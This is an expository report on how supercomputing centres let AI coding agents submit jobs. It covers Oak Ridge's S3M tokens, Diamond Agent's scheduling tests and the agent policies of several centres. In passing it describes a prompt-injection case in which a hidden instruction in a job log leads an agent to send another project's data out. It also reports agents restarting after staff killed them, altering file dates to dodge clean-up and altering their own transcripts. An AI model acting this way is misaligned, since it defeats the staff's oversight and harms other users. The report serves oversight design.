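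For each request, S3M checks the user's identity, the project and whether the project may use that machine. According to Skluzacek and colleagues, it also compares the request with the project's allocation and the centre's policies before anything runs. If a job request passes, S3M sends it to the scheduler. S3M logs all requests, including those that its internal services send to one another.

S3M also limits how fast programs can send requests, as *Enabling Seamless Transitions from Experimental to Production HPC for Interactive Workflows* (2025) describes. The limit could prevent rapid scheduler queries like those Isambard-AI's operators saw.

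A token can still permit more than a task requires. The details OLCF lists for each token include the project, the expiry date and a description written by the user, but no maximum job size or list of permitted files. If two tasks in the same project both need to submit jobs, their tokens could be identical except for the description and dates. OLCF's *Token Management* advises users to request only the permissions they need. A draft policy from August 2025 makes the person who creates a token responsible for any misuse, even accidental misuse.

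### How far S3M had got by 2026

In 2025, S3M was available only to internal users on some of OLCF's clusters, and its developers were working towards using it on Frontier. In 2026, its documentation still called it an early release, and OLCF's *Overview* told users to treat it as a test service and not to rely on it for production work. In May 2026, OLCF's *Compute* listed Defiant, Odo, Wombat and Quokka, but not Frontier, as the machines that accepted jobs through S3M.

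S3M may have become available on Frontier later that summer. August training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) describe an agent called Trinity that takes requests in ordinary language and submits jobs at three US centres. The slides list Frontier among Trinity's machines and S3M among its interfaces.

S3M tokens also give access to language models that run at Oak Ridge. To use these models, a project has to write to OLCF and explain why it needs them. One of them is gpt-oss-120b, which Argonne's agents used to screen materials on Aurora. A research group could therefore run both an agent's model and the agent's simulations at the same centre, without sending data to a commercial supplier.

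### Oak Ridge's autonomous experiments

Oak Ridge has tested agents in experiments that combine laboratory equipment with its computers. Rosendo, DeWitt and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents for Enabling Autonomous Experiments*, connected agents to a simulated 3D-printing facility through programmable interfaces. The agents used the results so far to help decide how to print each layer. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), which covers the same project, warns that one bad decision can affect every later layer, and therefore calls for a record that links each decision to the data behind it.

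*Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment, a 40-day study of how 360 pennycress plants responded to nickel. Cameras photographed the plants automatically, and a program on Frontier outlined each plant in the images so that other software could measure its leaves. Biologists asked questions through an agent in the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud, and a second agent ran on a Frontier login node.

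The two agents exchanged messages through a service that S3M provides, because they could not contact each other directly. Both connected outwards to this service, so neither site had to accept new incoming connections. The agents needed Frontier for only some questions, because an hourly process without a language model had already analysed most of the images. When a question needed a new analysis, the first agent discussed the plan with the biologist and sent it to Frontier only after the biologist confirmed it.

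S3M carried the messages, but the agent on the login node started the image analysis through Parsl, as the agents on Aurora did, so S3M's checks on job requests presumably did not apply. The experiment shows that S3M's messaging works in a real study, but it did not test whether scoped tokens can limit computing time.

In one example, the agents found that the leaf area of five plants had fallen by more than 30 per cent within a day and suggested a watering fault as the cause. Technicians watered the plants, and by the next morning four of the five had recovered. Under the old method, biologists spent about twelve hours analysing a campaign and got their results only after it ended, which would have been too late for these plants. Most answers now arrive within minutes, although a new analysis can take up to two hours when Frontier's queue is busy. Recording the provenance of every step added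 less than 1 per cent to the running time.

### A job ten times larger than planned

Suppose a researcher wants to run the largest titanium dioxide calculation on 10 nodes for two hours, which would use 20 node-hours. The agent mistakenly requests 100 nodes, so the job could use up to 200 node-hours.

LARA-HPC would probably let this job through. The number of nodes is a blank in the template, and the published version sets no maximum. The dry run would not catch the mistake, because it looks for too little memory and 100 nodes have plenty. The job would stop only if Fugaku's queue had a limit below 100 nodes or the user noticed the number. Whoever sets up the system could prevent the mistake with a line of code that rejects requests for more than, say, 12 nodes.

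With S3M, the agent supplies both the number of nodes and the job script. The example queue in OLCF's documentation accepts at most four nodes per job, so the scheduler would reject both the 100-node job and the planned 10-node one. On a larger queue, the project's allocation might be the only remaining limit, and the 100-node job would use only about 1 per cent of a typical discretionary allocation on Frontier. S3M would log the request, but somebody would have to read the log and cancel the job before it finished.

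Other mistakes have different outcomes. The table assumes that LARA-HPC uses the published template and that the S3M token permits job submission.

| The agent's mistake | LARA-HPC | S3M |
|---|---|---|
| Requests 100 nodes instead of 10 | Goes through unless the queue has a lower limit | Goes through if the queue and allocation permit it |
| Requests 20 hours instead of 2 | Impossible, because the template fixes the time | Goes through if the queue and allocation permit it |
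| Submits the same 10-node job ten times | Goes through | Goes through if the allocation permits it, unless the token is for a single use |
| Charges another project | Impossible, because the template fixes the project | Refused, because the token covers one project |

A user of S3M could prevent the repeated submissions by giving the agent a single-use token to submit the job and a read-only token to check its progress. These tokens would not limit the job's size. A size limit would be a natural addition, because S3M already limits the size of its messaging services. In an example from OLCF's *API Reference*, a user can request at most four processors and four gigabytes of memory for each part of such a service.

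The two systems also differ in how they can be bypassed. LARA-HPC's template restricts an agent only while the user runs it through LARA-HPC, so the user can bypass it by giving an ordinary coding assistant a login to Fugaku. OLCF enforces S3M's limits itself, so they apply whichever harness the user chooses. But an agent that can also use a login node, like the one in the plant experiment, can submit jobs without going through S3M. The strongest arrangement would combine a template that limits each job with a token that is the agent's only way into the machine.

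### What the restrictions cost

Tighter restrictions leave an agent less room to explore. Dawson and colleagues accept this criticism of fixed tools, so LARA-HPC lets the agent write new code and then checks it, which restores some of the freedom that the template took away. The code runs on Fugaku with the user's access, and the checks they describe cover its syntax, its use of BigDFT and the physical settings, but not which files it opens. A script could pass every check and still overwrite a colleague's data in a shared folder. The developers say that future systems will need a sandbox, a closed environment that controls access to data, software and computers.

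Somebody also has to define what the agent may do. With LARA-HPC, a person writes a template for each machine and can reuse it for many tasks. With S3M, a researcher would have to create a new token for each task to keep tasks separate. Many would probably create one token with broad permissions and a late expiry date instead, which would remove much of the benefit. Exploratory research is harder to define in advance because the researcher may not know at the start which files or how much computing time the work will need. Li leaves open how users should define such a task and whether the harness, scheduler, file system or a separate monitor should enforce the limits.

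Even a perfectly enforced scope would not make an agent's science right, so researchers would still need the independent checks that exposed errors in other agents' work. Dawson and colleagues agree that a job can pass the dry run and still use a weak method. Their review stage is meant to address this problem, but it is unfinished. In the plant experiment, a user can ask a language model to compare a report with the record of what ran. Rosendo and colleagues write that experts must still review the results, because a model misses some errors when it checks its own work.

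A sample conversation in their paper illustrates why. The agent listed the five plants with the largest leaf area. The top plant, grown in soil with nickel, had a leaf area of 110.2 square millimetres. The agent described this as "well above the control plants" and concluded that the plant tolerated nickel well. But two plants grown without nickel were on the same list, at 108.3 and 107.2. A difference of about 2 or 3 per cent between single plants is far too little evidence for that conclusion.

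## One agent across four US supercomputers: Diamond Agent

LARA-HPC and S3M each restrict an agent at a single computing centre. Diamond Agent, which its developers presented in September 2026, lets one agent use four US supercomputers from outside their login nodes. The four are Delta and DeltaAI at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, Anvil at Purdue University in Indiana, and Vista at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC).

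To choose among the four machines by hand, a researcher with computing time on all of them would have to log in to each one, compare the queues, rewrite the job request to fit the chosen centre's rules, copy the data there and keep track of which job was running where. They might also have to rebuild the software, because programs compiled for the x86 processors in Delta and Anvil do not run on the Arm processors in DeltaAI and Vista, or vice versa. Diamond Agent takes over much of this work for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

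Diamond Agent reaches the machines through Diamond, an existing web platform for running AI jobs. According to NCSA's user guide, *Diamond*, researchers sign in through Globus, a service for moving data and running programs at remote sites, and must already have an allocation on the machine. At each centre, a small program called an endpoint receives commands and carries them out, so the language model does not run on the login nodes. In the developers' tests, however, the endpoints for three of the machines did run on login nodes, while the fourth machine, Delta, had an endpoint shared by many users.

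### From observation to result

The agent splits the work with a control service, a program that runs all the time and makes decisions without a language model. Each experiment goes through five steps: observe, plan, act, yield and resume.

The service observes each centre by collecting the number of free processors and the length of the queues, which it combines with a stored profile of the machine's hardware and rules. In a 27-hour test, it took 543 snapshots of the four machines, about one every three minutes. The information was about three minutes old on average and never older than seven. That is recent enough for choosing a queue, and the rate of checking fits TACC's advice that scripts check on jobs once every few minutes. But if every research group ran its own copy of the service, the centres would receive the same queries many times over.

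The agent then decides what to compute, prepares the code and drafts a resource request. The request includes a minimum and maximum for each resource, any hardware the job depends on, and a reason. A researcher can write this request instead. The service checks the request, chooses a machine and a job size, and submits the job in the format that machine's scheduler accepts. It can also use Globus to copy the data, so that large files don't pass through the agent.

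After submitting a job, the agent becomes inactive while the service watches the job. When the job finishes, fails or reaches a milestone registered in advance, the service wakes the agent with a short message giving the job's new state, the location of the results and the permitted next steps. The agent then requests only the output it needs. The service saves its records as it runs, so it can find its running jobs again after a restart.

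### Waiting without checking

In *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows*, Livermore researchers Sochat and Milroy (2026) found that agents left to choose how to wait for a job often waited longer than necessary, leaving computers idle. The agents could be notified when something happened to a job, but they more often paused for a fixed time, and they lengthened the pauses as an experiment went on. Many of their errors came from reading the log of an unfinished job and concluding that the job had failed. Sochat and Milroy recommend requiring agents to use notifications, and Diamond Agent's cycle relies on them.

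Its developers tested this with two complete workflows. Claude Code adapted SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in images, on one of Delta's processors and was inactive for 37 minutes. Codex used DeltaAI and was inactive for 84 minutes. Neither checked its job's status during that time. The developers calculate that an agent checking every five minutes would have made 8 queries in the first workflow and 17 in the second, but they did not run one for comparison. So few queries would put little load on a scheduler, though a loop that checked every second would have made thousands.

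The two workflows show that an agent can stop and later continue with the result. They are too few to show how often a wake-up message fails to arrive, which would leave a finished result unread. The developers acknowledge that other workflow software could monitor the jobs just as well. Diamond Agent's contribution is to combine job monitoring with choosing machines and moving data.

### What the agent may decide

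The agent may choose experiments, read results and draft the resource request. Fixed rules determine whether the user is authorised to use a machine, where the job runs, its size, its time limit, how many times the service may retry it and whether the project has enough allocation. The service removes any option that breaks a rule, then compares the speeds of the rest. When the developers tested the service by asking for at least 200 gigabytes of memory per accelerator, it rejected every machine and gave a reason for each.

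Checking whether a job suits a machine can prevent many failures. In *Descriptive Dispatch of Computational Work*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) tried a similar division of work on six small cloud clusters. An agent examined packaged scientific programs and described the kind of processor, network and memory each one needed, and a conventional scheduler then picked the cluster. With these descriptions, 87 per cent of 110 jobs ran successfully, compared with 48 per cent of another 110 without them, and no jobs landed on the wrong kind of processor. But the baseline was easy to beat. Without the descriptions, the scheduler had little to distinguish the clusters and broke ties at random, whereas most researchers would at least know which processor their program was built for.

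Diamond Agent also keeps passwords, keys and login tokens out of the model's prompt, so a prompt injection cannot make the model reveal them from its prompt. But, as with LARA-HPC, the code the agent submits runs with all the user's permissions and without a sandbox, so a script could still read a key the user left in a home folder.

### How the service chooses a machine

From the options that pass every rule, the service picks the one with the lowest estimated completion time:

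completion time = waiting time + running time + preparation time.

The service estimates the waiting time from the free processors and the queue, and the running time from earlier runs or the request itself. It counts preparation time, which is the time needed to set up the software, only if it has a figure for it.

Suppose a job needs four GPUs and the project has an account on three machines. The numbers here are invented.

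| | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 10 min | 5 min | 40 min |
| Running | 180 min | 90 min | 105 min |
| Preparation | 10 min | 5 min | 15 min |
| Total | 200 min | 100 min | 160 min |
| GPU-hours needed to run | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| GPU-hours left | 40 | 4 | 30 |

Machine B would finish first, but the job needs 6 GPU-hours there and the project has only 4, so the budget rule excludes it. The service sends the job to C, which should finish 40 minutes before A even though A has the shorter queue. *Hierarchical Server Architecture for Agentic Science* (2026) describes the common alternative of sending a job to several clusters and keeping the first copy that starts. Between A and C, that method would choose A and deliver the result later.

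The placement rule ignores the time needed to move data. If the input files were already on A and took an hour to copy to C, the job would take 220 minutes on C, and A would be the better choice. The developers plan to include this time in a later version. If a project has enough GPU-hours left for either option, the service compares how many each would use only when the two tie on time, so a job could use twice as many GPU-hours to finish one minute sooner.

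#### How large a job to request

The service sets the job's size before it chooses the machine. It starts from the maximum requested and reduces it only if the machine lacks the capacity or the centre does not allow that size. This worked well when an agent asked for between 4 and 64 processors to prepare some data. The job finished in an average of 42 seconds with 64 processors and 226 seconds with 4. It would have computed even faster with 128, but in a trial it waited more than half an hour in the queue.

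The same method did badly with a job that trained an AI model. The agent suggested one to four GPUs, and the service chose four. Training ran almost four times as fast on four GPUs as on one, but the wait for four was longer, so the job took 345 seconds in total, compared with 58 seconds on one. The service's choice was based on how many GPUs the job could use and did not account for the wait. The developers tested only three such requests, so it is unclear how often this happens.

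### The test of placement

To test how well each method chose a machine, the developers submitted identical jobs to several machines within seconds of one another and recorded which finished first. They ran 19 rounds, with 83 jobs in all, and compared the machine each method would have picked with the fastest one in that round.

| Method | Median extra time | Average completion time | Rounds in which it picked the fastest |
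|---|---|---|---|
| Always use Delta | 42 s | 1,422 s | 0% |
| Shortest queue | 4 s | 738 s | 47% |
| Diamond Agent's rule | 4 s | 817 s | 47% |
| Fastest machine, known afterwards | 0 s | 281 s | 100% |

The median extra time fell from 42 seconds to 4, which the developers describe as a 10.5-fold reduction. Saving 38 seconds hardly matters to a researcher whose simulation runs for hours. A better reason to use the system is that it saved an average of about ten minutes per job compared with always using Delta, mostly by avoiding occasional long waits.

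That saving is uncertain, because all 19 rounds took place within about four hours and one busy spell on Delta could account for much of it. Delta was also a weak baseline, since it won no rounds. If one of the other machines was usually fastest that day, a researcher who always used it might have done nearly as well as the agent. The developers give no results for always using Anvil, DeltaAI or Vista.

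Simply choosing the shortest queue gave the same median extra time as Diamond Agent's rule and a lower average completion time. Diamond Agent's rule had the lower median completion time, 196 seconds compared with 322, but a few of its four-GPU jobs waited much longer than expected. The developers conclude that Diamond Agent's estimates are not yet accurate enough for larger requests. This is a serious limitation because large jobs are the main reason to use a supercomputer.

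The jobs in this test did no computing either. Each one sat idle for three or five minutes, so its running time was the same on every machine. The test therefore measured how well the service predicts queue waits. It didn't test the predictions of running and preparation time, and the choice between machines A and C above depended on those.

### What nobody checks after submission

Zheng and colleagues warned that an agent that relies on notifications can miss a simulation that keeps running but produces nonsense. If the output goes wrong in the first five minutes of a 12-hour run, the agent may stay inactive until the end, whereas one that checked the output every half-hour might cancel the job. A milestone, such as the saving of the first results, could wake the agent earlier, but somebody has to think of it before submitting the job.

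The service can also retry a failed job, extend its time limit or move it to another machine, within set limits and without consulting the model. Suppose a faulty program hangs on four GPUs until it reaches a two-hour limit, and the service tries again with four hours. The two attempts use

4 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 24 GPU-hours

before either the agent or the researcher has looked into the cause. Retries make sense after a machine fault, but they waste time if the fault is in the program.

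Automatic recovery worked in the developers' tests. They had an agent ask the service to spread four 15-minute jobs across the four machines. Three ran, but the fourth was stuck in the queue on Anvil. After the other three had finished, the service moved it to Vista, and the whole set took about 32 minutes. Moving it sooner would have saved time, but the service had first tried to follow the agent's request to use four different machines.

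In another test, the developers cut the connection to one endpoint, and the service submitted a replacement job to Vista 34 seconds after detecting the loss. When the connection returned, the service cancelled the original job. In real use, the original might have kept running in the meantime, because losing contact with a centre does not stop its jobs. The project would then be charged for both copies. In its guidance on Globus, the Department of Energy advises teams to make retry behaviour explicit, including what happens if the same action runs twice.

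Automatic recovery could also work against a centre's staff. If staff at Purdue suspended an account because its jobs were overloading the file system, the service might treat this as an outage and send the same work to Texas. Staff at Isambard-AI have already seen tasks restart immediately after they killed them. With several centres, a task could restart at one whose staff don't know about the problem. The developers did not report testing this. A sensible rule would be to retry after a technical fault, but to stop the work at every centre and notify the researcher if a person has intervened.

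### Spending at several centres at once

Other agents can already use several public centres. Argonne National Laboratory's Trinity submits jobs at three Energy Department centres, runs all the time and serves many users at once. Slides from the laboratory mention more than 600 jobs. Diamond Agent's developers have also prepared it for three more machines, including Perlmutter at a national centre in California.

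An agent with access to several machines can waste much more computing time by repeating a mistake before anyone notices. Suppose a project has 500 GPU-hours on each of four machines, and its agent keeps resubmitting a faulty 12-hour job that runs on four GPUs. Each run uses 48 GPU-hours. If each machine runs one job at a time with no waiting, the agent would use 480 GPU-hours in five days on one machine, or 1,920 on all four, which is almost the project's whole allocation. Staff at each centre would see only one modest job running at a time, and somebody would have to add up the four accounts to find the total.

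Diamond Agent checks the credit at each site, which prevents it from using more than is available on any one machine. The developers also plan to add controls on the total computing time and model tokens used across a workflow. Without such a limit, a researcher who wants to use at most 200 GPU-hours on a study has to divide them among the machines in advance, and may leave some unused on a machine with a long queue.

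Public funding rules provide some protection. Researchers can get time on Delta, for example, through ACCESS, a programme that allocates time on research computers funded largely by the US National Science Foundation. It awards most projects credits, which the project's head must exchange for time on a particular machine. The centre that runs the machine can approve, change or decline each exchange. Projects can receive up to 400,000 credits at the lowest level and 3 million at the highest level that uses credits, according to ACCESS's *Use credits*. They get half at the start and the rest after a progress report.

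The head of a project could use these exchanges to limit an agent by converting only the credits needed for the next stage of the study. An agent with access to the machines but not to the exchange page could not use the remaining credits. This would take little effort for a study with a few long stages, but an agent that moved freely among four machines might often have to wait for the next approval.

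Credits could also serve as the common unit for a limit across centres. Their machines charge in different units (DeltaAI, for instance, charges in H100 GPU-hours, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations*), and a GPU-hour on one may deliver much more computing than on another. But ACCESS sets a fixed exchange rate for each machine, with one credit worth roughly one core-hour, according to its *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. The control service could convert each job's charge to credits, subtract it from a single budget for the study and refuse any job that exceeded what was left. It would have to reserve each job's maximum charge at submission, because otherwise four jobs submitted together could each be approved against the same remaining credits.

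Such a limit would have to come from the project or its software, because no centre controls how much computing time the project uses at the others. ACCESS expects the head of a project to know its total use. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* makes users of the university's computing centre accountable for everything an agent does under their account. A student could therefore be responsible for an agent's jobs at Purdue, while the professor who heads the project is expected to notice that the same agent is using up the project's time in Illinois.

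## The rules computing centres set for agents

Computing centres largely agree that users are responsible for what their agents do. They disagree on whether an agent may submit a job without asking and on which computer the agent should run. Few of the rules are dated, but those that are dated are recent. TACC last updated its rules on 6 July 2026, and Aalto University in Finland was advertising new guidance for its Triton cluster by early May.

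### From encouragement to prohibition

In Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC*, the Triton staff encourage researchers to use agents responsibly, although the university has no officially approved way to use them on its systems. The staff ask users to report which agent they run and how. They also provide sample instructions for an agent's settings that tell it to ask before submitting or cancelling jobs, deleting files or changing permissions. These instructions are requests to a language model, and Aalto warns that an agent's configuration does not make it safe by itself.

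The University of Arizona has the strictest rules. Its *Agentic AI* prohibits an agent from submitting a job or executing a system command unless the user has explicitly approved that action. The longer version, *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows*, prohibits any workflow in which an agent acts repeatedly without approval for each action until it reaches a goal. Examples include changing code, running it and trying again; choosing the next job based on earlier results; and starting helper agents. Under the policy, telling the agent in its prompt to be careful does not count as human oversight.

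Arizona's policy would rule out the screening campaign on Aurora, ChatAtom's series of runs and the Los Alamos agent's repair loop. It may also cover older software such as Colmena, which has no language model but uses machine learning to choose the next simulation. The university encourages ordinary machine learning, but its definition of agentic AI includes any "AI-enabled application" that can submit jobs.

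Purdue's computing centre, RCAC, takes nearly the opposite view. Lentner (2026), in *Hello Computer*, summed up its approach as "Proactive engagement, not prohibition". RCAC puts files on its clusters that describe the queues, processors and storage, because general-purpose models often get these details wrong. In one file, RCAC tells agents that they have exactly their user's privileges "and nothing more". It also supplies MCP servers that connect agents to its clusters, and calls all of these tools prototypes.

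The national centres mostly allow agents as well. NERSC, the Energy Department centre in California that runs Perlmutter, permits them as assistants directed by their users but prohibits using them to get around access controls or to test security. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which runs Aurora, allows agents but gives no help with setting them up, according to its *AI Guidance*. Every user and project head at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) must accept its *Computing Policy* to get access.

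The table compares seven centres that have published detailed rules or guidance.

| Centre | What needs the user's approval | Where agents may run | What staff may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona | Every job and system command | Heavy work on compute nodes only | End the agent and its jobs at once |
| NSF NCAR | Every command | Login nodes for light work | Not stated |
| Aalto Scientific Computing | Jobs, deletions and changes of permissions, in the sample instructions | A separate login server | Kill agents that threaten stability |
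| Purdue RCAC | Destructive or irreversible actions | The user's own computer, or login nodes for light work | Stop an agent without notice |
| NERSC | Changes outside the agent's working folder, in the recommended setup | Login nodes for light work | Not stated |
| LUMI | No general rule, but agents that ask are preferred | LUMI or the user's own computer, in a container | End disruptive processes |
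| TACC | Not stated | Compute nodes only | Reduce access or take administrative action |

NSF NCAR tells users never to turn on the mode that runs commands without asking, so they, like Arizona's users, should approve every command. However, it suggests that they contact the help desk before an agent drives a large experiment, which implies that such experiments can go ahead.

### Where the agent runs

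NERSC and Purdue RCAC give conflicting advice about where to run an agent. NERSC considers Claude Code appropriate for its work only in the versions that run on Perlmutter itself. Purdue RCAC recommends running the agent on the user's own machine and connecting to the cluster from there. Staff can see and stop the processes of an agent that runs on the cluster. Running the agent on the user's machine puts less load on the login nodes, but staff then see only the commands that arrive, and they may have to suspend the user's access to stop it.

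TACC's restriction to compute nodes protects the login nodes but charges the project for the time an agent spends waiting for its model to reply. At Harvard, the agents' processes had a median age of 7.5 days. An agent that held one compute node for that long would use

7.5 × 24 = 180 node-hours

before counting any jobs it submitted. Time limits would normally end the session much sooner, and the charge at least gives users a reason to close idle agents.

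ALCF recommends compute nodes too, but it also caps the number of processes and threads each user can run on a login node. Once a user reaches the cap, the operating system blocks new ones. The cap applies whether a person or an agent started the processes, so staff don't have to tell them apart.

Centres differ even on simple advice, such as how often to check the queue. Aalto's sample instructions tell agents to wait at least 15 seconds between checks, while TACC wants scripts to check once every few minutes. During a 12-hour job, an agent following Aalto's minimum could make 2,880 checks, compared with 240 at three-minute intervals. A researcher who copied the Aalto instructions to a TACC machine would therefore go against TACC's advice without noticing.

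### Which data outside models may receive

Most coding agents send what they read to a company's servers, and Harvard has the strictest rules on this. Its research computing group, FASRC, permits generative AI tools only for public, non-sensitive data unless a contract with the provider covers more, according to the Kempner Institute. FASRC also prohibits personal accounts and API keys for work on the cluster. Taken literally, the limit to public data would exclude many unpublished results, so what an agent may read depends heavily on Harvard's contracts with providers.

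LUMI and Aalto tell users never to process confidential data with an agent and to use synthetic data instead. Aalto adds that providers may keep queries for up to five years for Claude and 30 days for OpenAI. Synthetic data works well for developing a program, but an agent interpreting an experiment needs the real measurements.

A centre can reduce the conflict by running models itself. Virginia Tech ARC's *Coding Agents and IDEs* explains how to connect Claude Code and other harnesses to language models on the university's own service. The data then don't have to go to an outside model provider, although the agent can still send them elsewhere if it has internet access.

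### Who answers for a mistake

All seven centres in the table hold the user responsible. LUMI calls the person who starts an agent "ultimately and unequivocally accountable for it". The University of Wisconsin–Madison's Center for High Throughput Computing warns that "The agent did it" is no excuse for deleted data or exposed passwords (CHTC).

This rule is reasonable because the user chose the agent, set its task and can often stop it soonest. A centre can suspend a user's account but has little power over the company that trained the model. The rule also means staff don't have to prove who issued a command, which required a special monitoring program at Harvard.

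The rule is harder to defend when somebody else caused the mistake. The user would be accountable if a hidden instruction in a colleague's file made an agent delete a shared folder. The user would also be accountable if an agent wasted an allocation by following Purdue's own out-of-date description of a queue.

One solution would be to require the user in every case to stop the agent, report the damage and help repair it, but to make any penalty depend on whether they had taken reasonable precautions, such as limiting the agent to one folder. Arizona's policy allows for this. After stopping an agent, staff try to contact the user to find out what happened, and the policy mentions restricting access only for repeated or significant violations.

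On LUMI, a user held responsible for an agent's deletions may still be unable to restore the data, because the file systems have no backups. The ALCF (2026) access terms of 18 May give project heads a duty of oversight, so responsibility may also extend beyond the user.

Staff need records to work out what went wrong. Purdue RCAC routinely logs the programs that users run and the contents of their job scripts. These records show what an agent submitted, but not whether the user asked for it. Arizona expects researchers to help reconstruct incidents, but its policy does not require them to keep the agent's transcript. Such a requirement would be a small burden. The centre would have to store the transcripts where agents cannot change them, because some of OpenAI's agents altered theirs.

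### Three possible policies

#### Approval for every action

The best argument for requiring approval is that an agent can do irreversible damage faster than anyone can react. A person who reads each command before it runs may catch a mistake that the programmed limits didn't anticipate. Arizona's staff add that agents can behave unpredictably, get around safeguards and act in ways that are hard to reconstruct. The incidents at OpenAI support all three concerns. The policy also needs no new software, which matters to a small centre.

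Enforcing the rule against unsupervised agents is much harder. Zheng and colleagues point out that banning agents would give up their benefits, and that agents use the same commands, files and scheduler as people. Arizona's staff may therefore stop activity that looks like an unsupervised agent before they know what the user intended. But an ordinary script that resubmits jobs overnight can look much the same, so staff will probably stop some permitted work. A user who ignores the rule and runs an agent slowly may still escape notice.

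#### Ordinary use of an account

TACC and Purdue come closest to treating an agent's work as the account holder's own. The argument for this is that other users suffer the same harm whoever causes it. A rule against overloading the file system covers a person, a script and an agent, and doesn't need rewriting when a new kind of tool appears. TACC, for example, already prohibits users from changing files' dates to avoid automatic clean-up, which some of the Harvard agents did.

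Centres designed their limits for people, so the limits work less well on agents. Charges for computing time, for example, do not discourage an agent from constantly querying the scheduler, and staff warn users only after the harm is done. Zheng and colleagues expect such problems to grow as more researchers adopt agents.

#### Agents as registered users

Zheng and colleagues prefer to make agents "first-class principals", meaning the centre recognises them as users in their own right, with interfaces and policies designed for them. In practice, each agent could have its own identity, linked to a responsible person, and its own limits on jobs, queries and file operations. Logs would then separate the agent's actions from the person's. Staff could suspend the agent without locking the person out, which is difficult when the two share an account.

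Oak Ridge's S3M already does part of this by using a separate project account to run jobs submitted with a token. None of the seven centres describes a full registration scheme in its guidance, so nobody knows how well one would work or how much staff time it would take.

Users could also easily avoid registration by starting an agent from an ordinary login. Centres would have to reward registration, for example with a faster queue for small tests or a message when a job finishes. They could also supply ready-to-use agents. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, updated on 16 July 2026, describes Claude Code and Codex on the University of Southern California's clusters with a "safety layer" meant to prevent disruption. If such a version is convenient, fewer researchers will install their own.

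Registration seems the best of the three policies for a large centre where agents submit jobs unattended, because it lets staff limit agents without slowing down human users. It would add little to the ordinary rules when a researcher uses an agent to edit code but runs every job personally.

### What approval costs

The case against approving every command rests mainly on the time it takes. Agents at Harvard issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, or about 212 an hour. If the user needs ten seconds to read and approve each one, the approvals take

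212 × 10 seconds = 2,120 seconds ≈ 35 minutes

for every hour of the agent's work. If the agent stops while it waits, an hour's work stretches to 95 minutes, and the user spends about 22 minutes of each hour approving commands. They also have to respond about every 27 seconds, which leaves little chance of doing anything else.

Approving only jobs takes much less time. Harvard's agents took a median of 16.3 minutes to revise and resubmit a job, which is about 3.7 submissions an hour. The table assumes that a job script takes two minutes to read and a plan takes 20, and, for simplicity, that the agent keeps working at the measured rate.

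| What the user approves | Approvals in eight hours | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Every command | 1,694 | 4.7 hours |
| Every job | 29 | 59 minutes |
| One plan | 1 | 20 minutes |

The figure for jobs could be much higher for an agent that submits many at once. If the jobs differ in only one setting, such as temperature, the user could sensibly approve them as a group. But at Livermore, one such approval could release 1,000 simulations.

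Requiring approval only for jobs would not prevent an agent from deleting a colleague's files, because deleting files does not require a job. Purdue's rule addresses this by requiring confirmation for destructive actions. This would probably add few interruptions. In 26 days at Harvard, agents run by 235 users issued 23,655 forced-delete commands, or about four a day for each user. The monitor probably missed many, but even at ten times the recorded number, spending 30 seconds on each would take a user only about 20 minutes a day.

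NERSC recommends letting the agent work freely in one folder and requiring permission for changes elsewhere, to avoid "approval fatigue" from constant routine requests. The agent can still read everything the user can, so this protects colleagues' files from changes but does not keep them private. For work without approval prompts, NERSC advises running the agent in a container that has read-only copies of shared data and no network access.

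Even a careful user can miss what a command does. If an agent writes a 300-line script and asks to run it, the user sees only a one-line request. Arizona requires approval of "the actions being performed", so the user should presumably read the whole script, which takes far longer than ten seconds.

Any approval required during the work stops the agent at night, as ARCADIA's checkpoints do. Approving a plan in advance avoids this delay, but the plan must then set a maximum number of node-hours and list the folders the agent may change. Technical limits like those of LARA-HPC and S3M could enforce parts of the plan.

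The Fred Hutch cancer research centre in Seattle applies a stricter form of plan approval. Its guidelines say that AI tools should write a workflow script for a person to review, not submit or manage jobs themselves. The reviewer can read the instructions that will run, and other researchers can repeat the work from the same script. But once the script is fixed, the AI cannot choose an unexpected next experiment the way Livermore's agents did, so this approach suits routine campaigns better than exploratory ones.

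### What existing security guidance covers

The main US security guidance for supercomputers is SP 800-223, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Li, it divides a computing centre into four zones (access, management, compute and storage) and analyses the threats to each. For example, a login node is in the access zone, and the shared file system is in the storage zone.

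Li considers these zones, login checks, file permissions and accounting still necessary when agents are used, but they all apply to the account rather than the individual task.

The rules assume that a human user intends the commands they run. That is usually true when a person types a permitted command, but an agent may issue the same command because the user asked for it, because the agent is mistaken, or because it is following a sentence in a file.

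In Li's example of a user with two projects, suppose the failed job's log contains a hidden instruction to include the other project's data in the analysis. The agent reads that data and sends it to its language model with the rest of its work. Network monitoring would detect an encrypted request to an approved service, like those it detects every few seconds. A log of the agent's actions would show that it opened the files, but not that an instruction in the job's log led it to do so.

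Like Zheng and colleagues, Li therefore wants software to track where each piece of text came from. Li also wants centres to control what agents send to outside models and to examine the actions of several agents together, because one agent could copy data into a shared folder and another could send it out. These are proposals for research, and some would need changes to the scheduler, the storage system or the network.

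Ordinary access terms also assume a human user. ALCF's ban on sharing accounts and passcode tokens clearly applies between two people, but it is less clear whether it applies when a user lets an agent work through a session they have already opened. LUMI has clarified how its own ban on sharing credentials applies to agents. An agent may use login keys on the user's own computer, but not on a system the user does not control, such as an online chatbot. The user may not get around this by starting a server on LUMI to relay the chatbot's commands.

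LUMI's distinction keeps the keys off other companies' computers, but an agent on a laptop still usually gets each command from a model on a company's servers.

More recent US government advice deals with agents directly, but the voluntary practices of October 2026 are mainly about training and testing. The Department of Energy's guidance for Genesis teams is closer to what a computing centre needs. It applies only to Genesis projects, so a university would have to adopt similar rules for its own cluster.
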